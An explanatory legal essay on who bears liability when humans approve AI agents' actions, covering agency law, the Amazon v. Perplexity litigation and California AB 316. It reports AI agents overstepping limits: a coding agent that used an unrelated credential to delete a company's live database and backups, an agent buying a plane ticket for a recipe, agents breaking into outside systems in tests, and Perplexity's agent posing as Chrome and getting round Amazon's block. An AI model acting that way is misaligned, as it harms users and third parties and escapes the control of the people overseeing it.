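# Who Is Liable When a Human Approves an AI Agent's Harmful Action

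## The parties, the approval and the law of agency

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions in pursuit of a goal. It can place orders, book travel, change files and write to customers. Software that only produces text can also do harm, but Riedl and Desai (2025) point out in *AI Agents and the Law* that a person must first read the text and act on it. An AI agent can do harm without that step. A request for approval puts a person back into the process.

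When an approved action causes harm, the loss may fall on the person who approved it, the organisation that deployed the AI agent, the company that built the agent, or the victim. In the common law, the largely judge-made law of the United States, England and many other countries, who bears the loss depends on what the person approved, when, with what information and on whose behalf.

### The parties and the forms of approval

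Four parties appear in almost every case. The developer builds the model or the AI agent and supplies it to others. The deployer puts the AI agent to work. The approver is the human who accepts an action the AI agent has proposed or already taken. An outsider is anyone else who deals with the AI agent or suffers harm from it. One person can fill two of these roles. For example, a consumer who lets an AI agent book a holiday is both deployer and approver.

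Several companies may also share the developer's role. *Agents Aren’t Agents*, a paper submitted anonymously to a 2026 machine-learning conference, distinguishes the company that trains the model, the host that gives it standing instructions and the business that adds its own prompts and tools. Before the user types anything, all three have shaped how the AI agent will behave.

Approval takes different forms. Some AI agents stop before an action and wait for a yes; Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, gives AutoGPT as an example. To avoid approving each action, a user can give standing permission for a whole class of them, such as every purchase below a set price. The original instruction may amount to a standing permission without anyone noticing. Kolt discusses a user who gives an AI agent $100,000 and tells it to turn that into $1 million within months by selling online. The user names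 no platform, type of transaction or marketing method, which leaves those choices to the AI agent. An AI agent may also act first, and the person may accept the result later by ticking an entry in a log or marking an order as approved.

The law treats consent given before an action differently from consent given after it. Prior approval, whether for one action or a class of them, is a question of actual authority, which is the power to act that a principal (the person or company for whom someone acts) has given in words or by implication. Only later approval can be ratification, which means adopting an earlier unauthorised act so that the law treats it as authorised from the start. For example, if an order takes effect when it reaches the supplier, a click to approve it one minute earlier is a question of actual authority, but a click one minute later can only be ratification, even though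 the button on the screen may look the same.

A vague approval can have more legal effect before an action than after it. DeMott, a Duke University law professor who led the drafting of the main American text on agency law, explains why in *Ratification*. Consent in advance can be very general. It may cover everything a representative does on the principal's behalf, without fixing the terms of any one deal. Ratification, which is consent after the action, requires more. The principal must know all the material facts, and the consent must identify the conduct that the principal is adopting.

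The same click may also affect what the agent is authorised to do later. DeMott notes that a principal who knowingly goes along with past actions may create authority for similar ones in future. A company that keeps accepting orders its AI agent had no permission to place may therefore be giving it permission to place similar orders.

### An example with two actions

Suppose a distributor uses an AI agent supplied by a software company. The agent sends one employee 180 approval requests a day, or one every two minutes and forty seconds across an eight-hour shift. The employee's spending limit is $50,000.

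In Action A, a purchase, the distributor needs 400 pumps at $60 each, a $24,000 order. The AI agent orders 4,000 without asking, at a cost of $240,000. The next morning, the employee marks the order approved, working from a summary that omits the quantity.

In Action B, the employee approves "remove unused storage" in advance. The AI agent then deletes a customer's records, and the customer loses $900,000.

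The distributor is the deployer, the employee is the approver and the software company is the developer. The pump supplier and the customer are outsiders. The employee approved both actions, but it is unclear what each approval covered. In Action A, the employee accepted the pump order after the agent had placed it, without seeing the figure that would have exposed the mistake, and the true price was nearly five times the spending limit. In Action B, the employee approved the storage clean-up beforehand, in three words that could be read as either covering the customer's records or plainly excluding them. Action A leaves a dispute over who must pay for 3,600 unwanted pumps, worth $216,000, whereas in Action B the customer has already suffered the damage and is seeking compensation.

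### What agency law does

Agency law governs cases in which one person's conduct changes another's legal position because the first represents the second. No single federal statute covers the subject in the United States, and the rules have developed state by state. Lawyers therefore rely heavily on a Restatement, which sets out common-law rules in numbered sections with comments and illustrations.

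Restatements come from the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practitioners and academics founded in 1923. It addresses them mainly to courts and describes them as reflecting the law "as it presently stands or might appropriately be stated by a court" (American Law Institute, 2025). The words "might appropriately be stated" give the drafters some room to improve on the cases. A Restatement is not itself law, but according to Gonzaga University School of Law's *Restatements*, courts usually give it more weight than other secondary sources, and some go further. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third Agency* reports that a federal appeals court applied the Restatement (Third) of Agency, the 2006 version, as the federal common law of agency in a suit over an unauthorised text-message advertisement.

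Section 1.01 in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency as the relationship that arises when a principal shows assent that another person "shall act on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control", and that person, the legal agent, agrees. The relationship is fiduciary, so the legal agent must put the principal's interests first.

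Whether someone is a legal agent does not depend on payment. In the bicycle-shop examples in Open Casebook's *Agency Law* (2025), a volunteer who repairs bicycles under the owner's detailed instructions is an agent. Someone who reads a job advertisement, walks in and starts serving customers is not an agent, because the owner never agreed to it.

Agency law determines who is party to a contract made through a legal agent. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) explains that if the legal agent has authority and tells the outsider who the principal is, the contract is between the principal and the outsider, and the legal agent is not a party. If the outsider does not know who the principal is, or that one exists, the legal agent becomes a party as well, since the outsider could not have judged whether an unknown principal was able to pay. Desai and Riedl also explain that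 the law binds principals because nobody could safely deal with a representative if principals could keep the profitable contracts and disown the bad ones.

Open Casebook gives the example of an assistant who receives $5 to fetch a cup of coffee and buys a $12,000 espresso machine on the employer's account. The assistant probably lacked actual authority, because no reasonable person would read the request as permission to buy the machine. The seller may still be able to hold the employer liable through apparent authority, ratification or estoppel. Apparent authority is a power to bind the principal that arises when the principal's own words or conduct lead an outsider to reasonably believe the agent has that power. Estoppel can make people liable if they deliberately or carelessly let an outsider rely on a false appearance of agency.

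A legal agent who commits a tort, which is a civil wrong such as carelessly damaging someone's property, always remains liable for it, according to Open Casebook's *Tort Liability* (2025). The principal is also liable if they authorised the conduct or ratified it afterwards. Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for a tort that an employee commits within the scope of the job, even if the employer neither authorised nor ratified it. DeMott observes that in the United States ratification probably matters more for torts and other wrongs than for contracts, whereas many other legal systems appear to use it only for contracts.

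The law also divides losses between the principal and the legal agent. Riedl and Desai describe a legal agent who is allowed to spend up to $100 on a delivery but spends $150. If the extra spending exceeded the legal agent's authority, the legal agent owes the $50. A legal agent who pays expenses within their authority can recover them from the principal.

### Why an AI agent is not a legal agent

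All these rules assume that the agent is a person, who can agree to serve, pay damages for a tort and repay the $50. The Restatement rejects the idea that software could fill that role. A comment to section 1.04, which Kolt quotes, states that a computer program "is not capable of acting as a principal or an agent" and adds, "At present, computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them."

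DeMott explains in *Agency Law in Cyberspace* that only a person can be a principal or a legal agent, where a person is anyone or anything that can hold legal rights and owe obligations. This includes companies and governments but not programs, which DeMott groups with typewriters, calculators and fax machines as objects that someone uses in dealing with others. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law on electronic contracts, uses the term "electronic agent", but its official commentary describes such a program as a tool of the person who uses it.

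Desai and Riedl reach the same conclusion by considering the purposes of agency law. Agency rests on consent, and software cannot consent to serve anyone. Agency law also controls legal agents through the threat of lost pay, damages and, at worst, prosecution, but software has no pay to lose and the threat of a lawsuit will not make it more careful.

*Agents Aren't Agents* also rejects getting around these objections by treating the AI agent as a subagent, a helper whom a legal agent appoints to do part of the work. A subagent must answer personally to the principal, but an AI agent has no assets with which to do so. A subagent must also put the principal's interests above those of the legal agent who appointed it, but an AI developer's instructions override the user's when the two conflict.

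### The uses of agency law that remain

Agency law still helps with AI agents in two ways, which carry very different legal weight. One is analogy, in which a lawyer or an engineer examines an AI agent as though it were a legal agent and asks what its instructions covered, what it disclosed and whose interests it served. Kolt uses agency law this way and expressly leaves aside its legal application to AI agents. Desai and Riedl draw from it a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet, then look to software design for ways to do so. Such reasoning may persuade a judge, or guide the people who draft a contract or build an approval screen, but it doesn't make anyone liable by itself.

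Agency law also applies directly to the humans and companies around the AI agent. *Agents Aren't Agents* imagines LitAI, a literary agency that uses AI agents to pitch new authors' manuscripts to publishers. When an author signs up, LitAI becomes the author's legal agent. The roles depend on who deploys the AI agent. A traveller who books a flight through an airline's own AI agent is an outsider dealing with the airline, even if the software seems to be working for the traveller.

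In the pump example, the employee agreed to work under the distributor's control and is therefore the distributor's agent in the full legal sense. The $50,000 limit restricts the employee's actual authority. The AI agent has no authority of its own, so when lawyers ask whether it "was authorised", they are, strictly speaking, asking what the distributor and its staff had agreed to let the software do. The answer depends on what people said and did, which the shorthand can obscure.

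### The case for treating AI agents as legal agents

Kolt describes the view that AI agents cannot be legal agents as the apparent consensus, but shows that it has weaker support than it appears to. The Restatement's drafters cited only one article for their position, published in 2000, and none of the earlier work that supported the opposite view. In some of that omitted work, from the 1990s, John Fischer argued that the law should treat a computer like a human legal agent when a principal uses it like one. Matthew Scherer later added that agency law was made for intelligent representatives who exercise discretion and sometimes depart from their instructions, a description that fits AI agents.

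Kolt also mentions, without adopting it, a possible way to reconcile the two camps by treating agency as a matter of degree, so that the more autonomous the AI agent is, the stronger the case for applying agency law. On that view, the words "at present" in the Restatement allow for a different rule as the technology advances. An article in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, argues on practical grounds that recognising sophisticated programs as legal agents would protect the people who use them and the people who deal with them, because many settled rules would then apply.

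The dissenters are right that the typewriter comparison no longer fits, because a typewriter does not choose a supplier or decide how many pumps to buy. But DeMott's main reason was that programs cannot hold rights or owe obligations, and greater autonomy does not change that. It would take a change in the law, such as a statute granting some AI systems legal personality.

Simon Chesterman, whose reply Kolt also quotes, argues that agency law stops being useful in the cases where AI systems cause the most trouble. A principal is not liable for acts that go beyond a legal agent's actual or apparent authority. The hardest cases will be those in which an AI agent has acted outside its user's control, and in those cases the agency model rests on the assumption that the AI system itself bears some underlying responsibility. On this dissenting view, the distributor in Action A could argue that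 its AI agent had authority to buy only 400 pumps. If the supplier could not then prove apparent authority or ratification, its only claim under agency law would be against the software, which has no assets.

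## Deciding whose act it legally was

An AI agent is not a legal person, so its actions have to count as the acts of some human or company before anyone can be liable for them. There are usually several candidates. The user gave the instruction, the developer's model chose the steps, and there may be a deployer between them. The most important American decision on how to choose among them is *Amazon v. Perplexity*, an online shopping dispute that reached a federal appeals court in 2026.

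### Amazon's dispute with Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet, which runs on the user's own computer. The browser's optional AI agent, the Assistant, can find and buy products on Amazon. Rijo (2026) explains in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that the Assistant sends screenshots of the browser to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. The browser itself exchanges data with Amazon in the ordinary way. The Assistant depends on both the user's direction and the servers' instructions.

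Amazon's objections began before Comet. *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter written as Amazon's lawyer, gives the company's account. In November 2024, Perplexity was placing customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts it managed, and it agreed to stop. In August 2025, Amazon found the Assistant operating in its store while Comet identified itself as Google's Chrome browser. Amazon added a technical block, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got around it. The letter, dated 31 October, gave Perplexity until 3 November to comply.

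Amazon also relied on its terms of service. *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cooley, says these terms require AI agents to identify themselves and to stay on the public parts of the site. Amazon alleged that the Assistant did neither.

Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar California statute. The CFAA carries criminal penalties but also allows civil claims. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, a plaintiff like Amazon must prove that the defendant intentionally accessed a protected computer, without authorisation or beyond it, and thereby obtained information and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

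### The March 2026 injunction

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney, of the federal trial court in northern California, granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity. A court can issue this kind of temporary order before trial if the plaintiff is likely to win and other conditions are met. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that the judge found "strong evidence" of a violation. The order barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's systems and told it to destroy the Amazon data the agents had obtained.

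The judge relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 appeals court decision. Power ran a service that combined people's social media accounts, and Facebook users had shared their login details with it. Power kept using Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. The court held that Power needed permission from Facebook as well as from the users. On that reasoning, a shopper's consent to the Assistant could not replace Amazon's consent.

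The lawyer Kieran McCarthy, in *When Can Amazon Block an Agentic AI Service* (2026), called the ruling "a shockingly poor effort" to apply the CFAA to AI agents. The order never took full effect. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, paused it while considering Perplexity's appeal.

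Judge Chesney had treated Perplexity as the visitor to Amazon's site and considered whether it had permission. At the appeal hearing in June, the judges questioned whether Perplexity was the visitor. Judge Eric Tung said, "Much of this case turns on the proper analogy." Stockopedia quotes him as suggesting one in which the user gives Perplexity a key and Perplexity then goes in.

### The Ninth Circuit's reasoning

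The Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction on 4 August 2026 in an opinion by Judge Milan Smith. It was the first federal appeals court to consider how the CFAA applies to AI agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

The court first ruled out the software itself. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and federal law defines that word to include individuals and companies. The Assistant, however advanced, was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Agency law takes the same position. Because the Assistant needed both its user and the company operating it remotely, the court still had to decide which of them had accessed the computer.

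The court then had to decide whether the user or Perplexity had "accessed" Amazon's computers. It followed *Van Buren v. United States*, a 2021 Supreme Court case that defined access as entering a computer system or a particular part of one. Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. They received screenshots from the user's computer and sent instructions to it. The court held that this alone did not count as entry, and that the user had accessed Amazon with the Assistant's help.

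Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in a customer's address and card details at checkout. Amazon answered that Perplexity itself had described the Assistant as behaving like an efficient human shopper. Rijo notes that the court did not choose between the two comparisons.

*Power Ventures* was harder to put aside because it was the court's own precedent. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the judges in that case had assumed that Power accessed Facebook's servers and focused on whether it had permission. Power's own systems had also directly caused messages to appear on Facebook. The panel compared the Assistant with the browser extension in a 2022 case, *Meta v. BrandTotal*. That extension collected data that Facebook had already sent to the user's computer. The Assistant did more, but neither company's servers contacted the website's servers.

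The court also relied on the rule of lenity, under which judges read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The rule applies even in a civil suit when the same words also define a crime. If Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers illegally, the shoppers who told the Assistant what to buy might have been guilty of helping it.

The California claim failed along with the federal one, although the state statute defines access more broadly and also covers a person who causes it. The panel held that the statute still focused on the person who accesses a site or causes the access, and that this person was the user. This part of the reasoning is less convincing, because a company whose servers send the Assistant its next instructions could fairly be described as causing at least some of the access, even if the company never enters the site itself.

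### How far the decision reaches

The panel limited its ruling, writing, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). In the same passage, the panel left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions in other contexts, including tort.

The decision is also preliminary. The court considered only whether Amazon was likely to succeed on the evidence so far, and the case has gone back to the trial court. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) points out that the panel did not decide whether Perplexity had authorisation or whether Amazon had proved enough loss. The panel also left open the possibility of a different result where a developer has more control over its AI agent.

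Liability can also depend on words other than "access". Shumaker, another law firm, notes that other statutes depend on what a person "knows", "intends", "obtains" or "causes", and a court may have to decide separately whose conduct or state of mind counts for each. Perplexity might "cause" a loss at a site it did not "access". In a negligence case, two parties can both cause the same damage, so a finding that the user acted would not clear the developer.

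Contract claims can also succeed where hacking claims fail. The data company hiQ won a CFAA ruling in the Ninth Circuit over its collection of public LinkedIn profiles. But Ropes & Gray reports that the trial court later found hiQ in breach of LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent ban.

Amazon first asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the August ruling, as Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reported. On 10 September the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that on 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with evidence from Perplexity's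 own servers. The August ruling depended heavily on an account of which computers communicated with which, so new evidence on that point could change the answer.

### Where the software runs and whose errand it is

Some of the ruling's supporters had asked the court for it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights organisation, had filed a brief on how Comet works, and the court adopted its description. EFF called the decision correct in both law and technology, and said that large companies too often use the CFAA to bully smaller ones that offer useful tools. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents* notes that the institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had also argued against Amazon's reading. McCarthy, who filed no brief that the post mentions, thought the court had replaced a bad precedent with a better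 one.

The main criticism is that the result depends on where the software runs. Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, agrees that Perplexity should win but doubts that this test will last. AI agents increasingly run on the developer's computers. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, for example, uses its own virtual computer. If a shopper gives that kind of agent the same instruction for the same purchase, the developer's machines contact Amazon directly, and the developer might become the one who accessed the site.

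Wu would instead look at whose task the AI agent was carrying out. If it was the user's, a court should presume that the developer shares the user's permission to enter the website. The website's operator could rebut this by showing that the developer had used the visit for its own purposes, such as a separate commercial project. The idea comes from agency law, where authority covers only the purpose for which the principal gave it. Wu also cites *Oracle v. Rimini Street*, in which a support company used automated tools to download material for Oracle's licensed customers. Oracle's terms prohibited the method, but the Ninth Circuit held that using it did not violate the California hacking law, because the customers had a right to the material.

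A website's operator cannot see the user's instruction, so it may struggle to tell whose errand a visit served. Wu answers that the operator can examine the requests reaching its servers and obtain the rest through the exchange of evidence in a lawsuit. The errand test is also less useful when an AI agent simply makes a mistake. If an agent orders ten times too many pumps while trying to do what its user wanted, Wu's test would treat the errand as the user's, which does little to settle who should pay for the error.

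Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and runs the blog that published McCarthy's post, raises a different concern in comments beneath it. The opinion implies that a software provider becomes the legal actor once it gives its users enough help, but it is not yet clear how much is enough. Goldman recalls a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster won against RMG, a company whose software helped ticket brokers buy scarce seats. As Goldman reads the facts, the brokers ran the software, while RMG gave continuing help by passing their requests through many internet addresses. Under the reasoning in *Perplexity*, Ticketmaster might have had a claim only against the brokers. Or the older case may show that Amazon can still win on other grounds.

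In the 2024 arrangement that Kaba's letter describes, orders went through Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed. It would be much harder to say that only the customer had accessed Amazon under that arrangement, even though the customer wanted the same thing from the same company.

### What this means for the person who gives the instruction

A ruling in the developer's favour can leave the user more exposed. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) observes that under the decision it is a person who accesses the site, and the difficulty is working out which person. Once the court decided it was the user, any remaining complaint about the visit had to start with the user's conduct.

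Most shoppers seem to face little risk under hacking law, because they have valid accounts. In *Van Buren*, a police sergeant took money to look up a number plate in a database he was entitled to use. Department policy forbade this, but the Supreme Court held that his forbidden purpose did not make the access unauthorised. Wu argues that a user who enters with a forbidden tool is in a similar position. However, the Court left open whether breaching limits other than a login check could make access unauthorised.

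The more immediate risk for users is breaking a contract. In a footnote, the Ninth Circuit said that its decision did not stop Amazon from regulating access through its terms of service for users. Those terms allow Amazon to close the accounts of customers who use AI agents against its rules, although Wu found no sign in the record that it had closed the account of anyone using the Assistant. When Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's AI agent, in September 2026, customers saw a message that the access violated conditions "to which our customers have agreed". A user can therefore break a contract through an AI agent without reading the contract or the pages the agent visited.

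The panel found it enough that the user had directed the Assistant to carry out the task, and did not require the user to approve each step. Someone who approves a specific purchase is even easier to identify as the person acting, because the approval ties them to that purchase as well as to the general goal. But the CFAA also requires intent. If a user asks for toilet paper and the AI agent breaks into a warehouse database to find some, the user did not obviously intend that access, and an approval that never mentioned the database would be little evidence of intent. Techdirt reports a similar view of AI agents that broke into outside systems during laboratory tests without any human having decided on the intrusion.

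### California's bar on blaming the AI

If the software is only a tool, a defendant should not be able to escape liability by saying that the software acted alone. California adopted this rule in Assembly Bill 316, which added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code and has been in force since 1 January 2026. Under that section, a defendant who developed, modified or used artificial intelligence that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue, as a defence, that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

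Air Canada had made a similar argument about its website chatbot in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* and lost. Under the California rule, plaintiffs do not have to contest the point again in each case. The rule covers every company in the chain, including one that modifies another developer's model.

AB 316 does not by itself make anyone liable. A customer who sues over a deleted file must still prove a recognised claim, such as negligence or breach of contract. The statute preserves the defendant's other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. A company can still show that the file had disappeared before its AI agent ran, that nobody could reasonably have expected this kind of damage, or that another company was at fault for a faulty update.

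Foreseeability will probably cause the most argument. A defendant has no defence in saying that the AI acted by itself, but may have one for the same event if it can prove that no careful company could have predicted what the AI did. That depends on what the company knew, tested and could have prevented, so the court would have to examine the company's own conduct. Merely saying that the system was unpredictable should not be enough, since a company that deploys unpredictable software can foresee that it will sometimes go wrong.

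AB 316 also differs from *Perplexity*, in which the Ninth Circuit had to decide whether the user or the developer had accessed a website, and chose the user. The California statute does not choose between them, so both may be defendants in the same case. Each can argue that the other was at fault, but neither can blame the software as though it were a third person.

### Whose acts were the pump order and the deletion?

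In Action A, the order for 4,000 pumps went out before the employee had approved anything. It was still legally the distributor's act, because the distributor was using the AI agent to buy pumps and the order named the distributor as the buyer. The commentary to the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act supports this conclusion.

Where the software ran makes little difference to who the buyer is. Suppose the AI agent ran on the software company's servers and sent the order for 4,000 pumps straight to the supplier. Under hacking law, that might be a reason to treat the software company as the one that accessed the supplier's system, but it would not make the software company the buyer.

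The distributor may still not owe the $240,000, because it can argue that it had given permission for only 400 pumps. If California law applied, the supplier might answer that this argument amounted to the autonomy defence. That would be only partly right, because the distributor would be relying on a limit it had set itself, which is an argument about its own consent. Its position would be weaker if it had set no clear limit and could say only that the software had chosen the number. AB 316 also may not apply at all, because a supplier suing for the price of goods may not be alleging that the AI caused it "harm".

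Action B fits the California statute much better, because the customer alleges that an AI agent caused the loss. The employee had instructed the agent in advance, as part of the job, so the instruction counts as the distributor's. The agent chose which files to delete, but in California neither the distributor, which used the agent, nor the software company, which developed it, could rely on that choice as a defence.

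The distributor could still argue that nobody would expect "remove unused storage" to apply to a customer's live records, and that the software company should have built in a check. The software company could reply that the distributor gave the AI agent access to those records and a vague instruction. Either might say that the customer should have kept a backup. The software company could not rely on *Perplexity* to avoid this dispute, because the panel expressly left tort claims open.

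The employee's position is less certain. Approving an AI agent's proposal arguably counts as "using" the agent, so AB 316 could also stop the employee from blaming the software. But the customer would still have to show that the employee did something wrong by approving those three words.

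## Checking whether the action was within the authority given

Even when an action counts as the deployer's, the deployer may object that nobody allowed it. In Action A, the distributor can admit that it was the buyer but deny that anyone agreed to buy 4,000 pumps. If a human purchasing clerk had placed the order, a court would apply the rules on actual authority, which also work to some extent for an AI agent.

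### How the test works for people

Under section 2.01 of the American Law Institute's Restatement, legal agents have actual authority to take an action if, when they act, they genuinely and reasonably believe that the principal wants them to take that action. The belief must rest on something the principal said or did. Under section 2.02, if the legal agent knows what the principal's words were intended to mean, that meaning governs. Otherwise, the words mean what a reasonable person in the legal agent's position would take them to mean, given the circumstances and the duty to put the principal first.

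Authority can be express or implied. Open Casebook's *Agency* gives the example of a principal who tells someone to drive a package across the country. The driver has express authority to deliver the package and implied authority to buy fuel, because the trip requires it, but neither kind of authority covers buying a games console on the way.

Implied authority can cover an expensive choice. In an example from Desai and Riedl, someone hands an assistant an urgent document at 3 p.m., says it must reach an office 250 miles away by 9 the next morning, and picks up the phone before the assistant can ask anything. The assistant pays $150 for FedEx, although UPS would have cost $100 and the postal service $75. Desai and Riedl think the assistant probably had authority to do this, because the task was urgent and there were no other instructions. A principal who leaves a choice open has to accept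 any reasonable choice the agent makes, even if it later looks wasteful.

An instruction also covers acts necessary or incidental to carrying it out. Desai and Riedl cite a case in which authority to recruit workers for a remote chicken-processing plant included authority to arrange their housing and transport. The American Law Institute's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018) describes *Dye v. Tamko*, in which roofers ordered and opened shingles whose packaging carried contract terms. The court held that those terms bound the homeowners who had hired the roofers. By the same reasoning, a user who tells an AI agent to buy something has probably agreed to the shop's ordinary terms.

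The incidental act can't be much bigger than the task, though. In one of Open Casebook's exercises, a woman's relatives authorise her to settle a lawsuit with a company that cuts timber on the family's land. That authority would not normally let her give the company the land.

### The plane ticket to Japan

OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* describes a user outside Japan who tells an AI agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund.

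A human assistant who bought the plane ticket would have no actual authority to do so. A plane ticket is not a baking supply, so the express instruction does not cover it. The flight is also not necessary or incidental to the task, because local shops sell eggs and cream cheese and "Japanese" describes the cake, not the place to shop. An assistant who thought a flight was needed should have asked before spending so much.

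The answer could change with the context, even if the instruction stayed almost the same. If a restaurant asks its buyer for an ingredient that only one shop in Kyoto sells, and the restaurant has paid for similar trips before, the ticket might be incidental to the purchase.

### What a click covers

Suppose the AI agent had first asked, "Buy the items needed for this recipe?" and, after the user clicked yes, the software had paid an airline instead. The user's approval could cover the words on the screen, the command to pay the airline, or the resulting purchase of a nonrefundable ticket.

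The Restatement's test relies on the words, read in context, because they are what the user agreed to. The user agreed to buy items for a recipe, and a reasonable reader would not expect those items to include a flight.

A developer could reply that the user pressed the button that triggered this exact command. That is a good argument if the screen displayed the command and the user could understand it. For example, an engineer who approves a visible instruction to delete a named database cannot complain about the deletion. The argument is much weaker if the command was hidden or written in code that the user had no reason to know.

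In another Open Casebook exercise, a photographer lets a business manager endorse and deposit cheques, and the manager understands that the permission covers nothing else. A magazine publisher sends a cheque printed with a statement that endorsing it releases all claims against the publisher, and the manager signs it. Signing is the same physical act either way, but under section 2.02 the manager had authority only to deposit the money, not to give up the photographer's claims. Similarly, a person who clicks a button to approve one action does not automatically approve whatever else the software attaches to that button.

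Approval of an act normally includes its obvious effects. Someone who agrees to empty a folder agrees to lose what is in it. But if emptying the folder also destroys the only backup, and nothing on the screen or in the circumstances suggested it would, the approval probably doesn't cover the loss of the backup.

Someone who clicks yes to a clear request has approved everything it describes, even if they didn't read it or were thinking about something else. How carefully people answer such requests in practice matters more for negligence than for authority.

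The approver's own authority also sets a limit. Suppose the employee in Action A had approved all 4,000 pumps in advance, on a screen that showed the quantity and the price. The AI agent would have done what the employee approved, but the employee could approve orders only up to $50,000, and this one cost $240,000. A lawyer has to check both what the distributor allowed the employee to approve and what the employee allowed the AI agent to do.

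### Single approvals and standing permissions

A single approval covers only the details shown on the screen. If the employee approves 400 pumps at $60 each and the price rises to $90 before the order goes out, the approval does not clearly cover the new total of $36,000, even though that is below the employee's spending limit.

A standing permission has to rely on more general limits, which leave more room for argument. Suppose the distributor lets its AI agent place any pump order below $50,000 without asking, and in one morning the agent places five orders of $48,000 each, totaling $240,000. Every order is within the limit. The distributor could argue that the limit was meant to make a person check large purchases, and that any sensible buyer would know not to avoid it by splitting an order. The supplier could answer that the distributor could have set a daily limit but did not. If the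 distributor's records showed that it needed only 400 pumps, the distributor's reading of the limit would be the better one.

Under section 3.10, a principal can revoke actual authority at any time, generally even after agreeing not to. The revocation takes effect when the legal agent has notice of it. After a single approval there may be only seconds to revoke it, but a standing permission can be withdrawn for as long as it lasts. A deployer that knew of a problem and left a standing permission in place will therefore find it harder to deny that it consented.

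The notice rule protects people who keep working in good faith because they have not heard that their authority has ended. Software does not need that protection. A deployer could therefore argue that its consent ended as soon as a manager told staff to stop using the AI agent. But a court might doubt that the deployer had withdrawn permission if nobody switched the agent off when they could have.

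Under section 3.09, authority also ends when circumstances change so much that the legal agent should realise the principal would no longer agree. This matters most for standing permissions, because more can change while they last. Riedl and Desai discuss an AI agent that buys groceries just after an outbreak of bird flu, and mention a real one that paid $31.43 for a dozen eggs, including taxes and fees. A price limit would have shown whether a user who asked for the usual groceries would rather go without eggs at that price or needed them whatever they cost.

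A single approval can go out of date too. If the employee's approval to "remove unused storage" waits overnight in a queue and a customer starts using the storage in the meantime, the storage no longer fits the description the employee approved.

### What can replace the legal agent's understanding

This test depends on what the legal agent reasonably understood, which is hard to apply to software. A human assistant can testify about what they thought the principal wanted, and a judge can decide whether to believe them. An AI agent can also explain its action, but an explanation generated afterwards is not a reliable record of why it acted. An AI agent also owes the deployer no duty of loyalty, which under section 2.02 helps fill gaps in the instructions given to a human agent.

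The most workable substitute is to ask what a reasonable person with the agent's instructions and information would have thought the deployer allowed. This keeps the requirement that the belief be reasonable but drops the requirement that the agent actually hold it. A court would not have to accept this adaptation of the Restatement's test.

The best evidence of the authority given is usually the instructions, together with a copy of the approval screen as the approver saw it. Logs can show what information the AI agent had, such as whether it received the figure of 400 pumps in Action A. Earlier actions that the deployer knew about and accepted also help show what it was willing to allow.

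Companies often give AI agents broad permissions to save time, so these are weak evidence of consent to everything they allow. A cleaner, for example, may have keys to every office without having permission to read the files. A narrow permission setting is good evidence of a limit, because someone probably chose it for a reason.

### The PocketOS deletion

An incident in April 2026 shows how much an AI agent's access can differ from its permission. PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use to manage bookings and customers. It kept its data with the hosting company Railway and used the AI coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that on 24 April the agent took nine seconds to delete the company's live database and the backups stored with it.

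According to Crane, the AI agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system that engineers use for testing. It ran into a problem with a credential (a kind of password for software) and set out to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It searched for another credential to do this and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created that credential to add and remove web domains, but it also worked for deleting live data, and Railway's system carried out the request without requiring confirmation.

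Railway agrees on the main point. Writing for the company in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab says the AI agent "wasn't told to delete a database". Railway's system accepted the request because the credential was valid.

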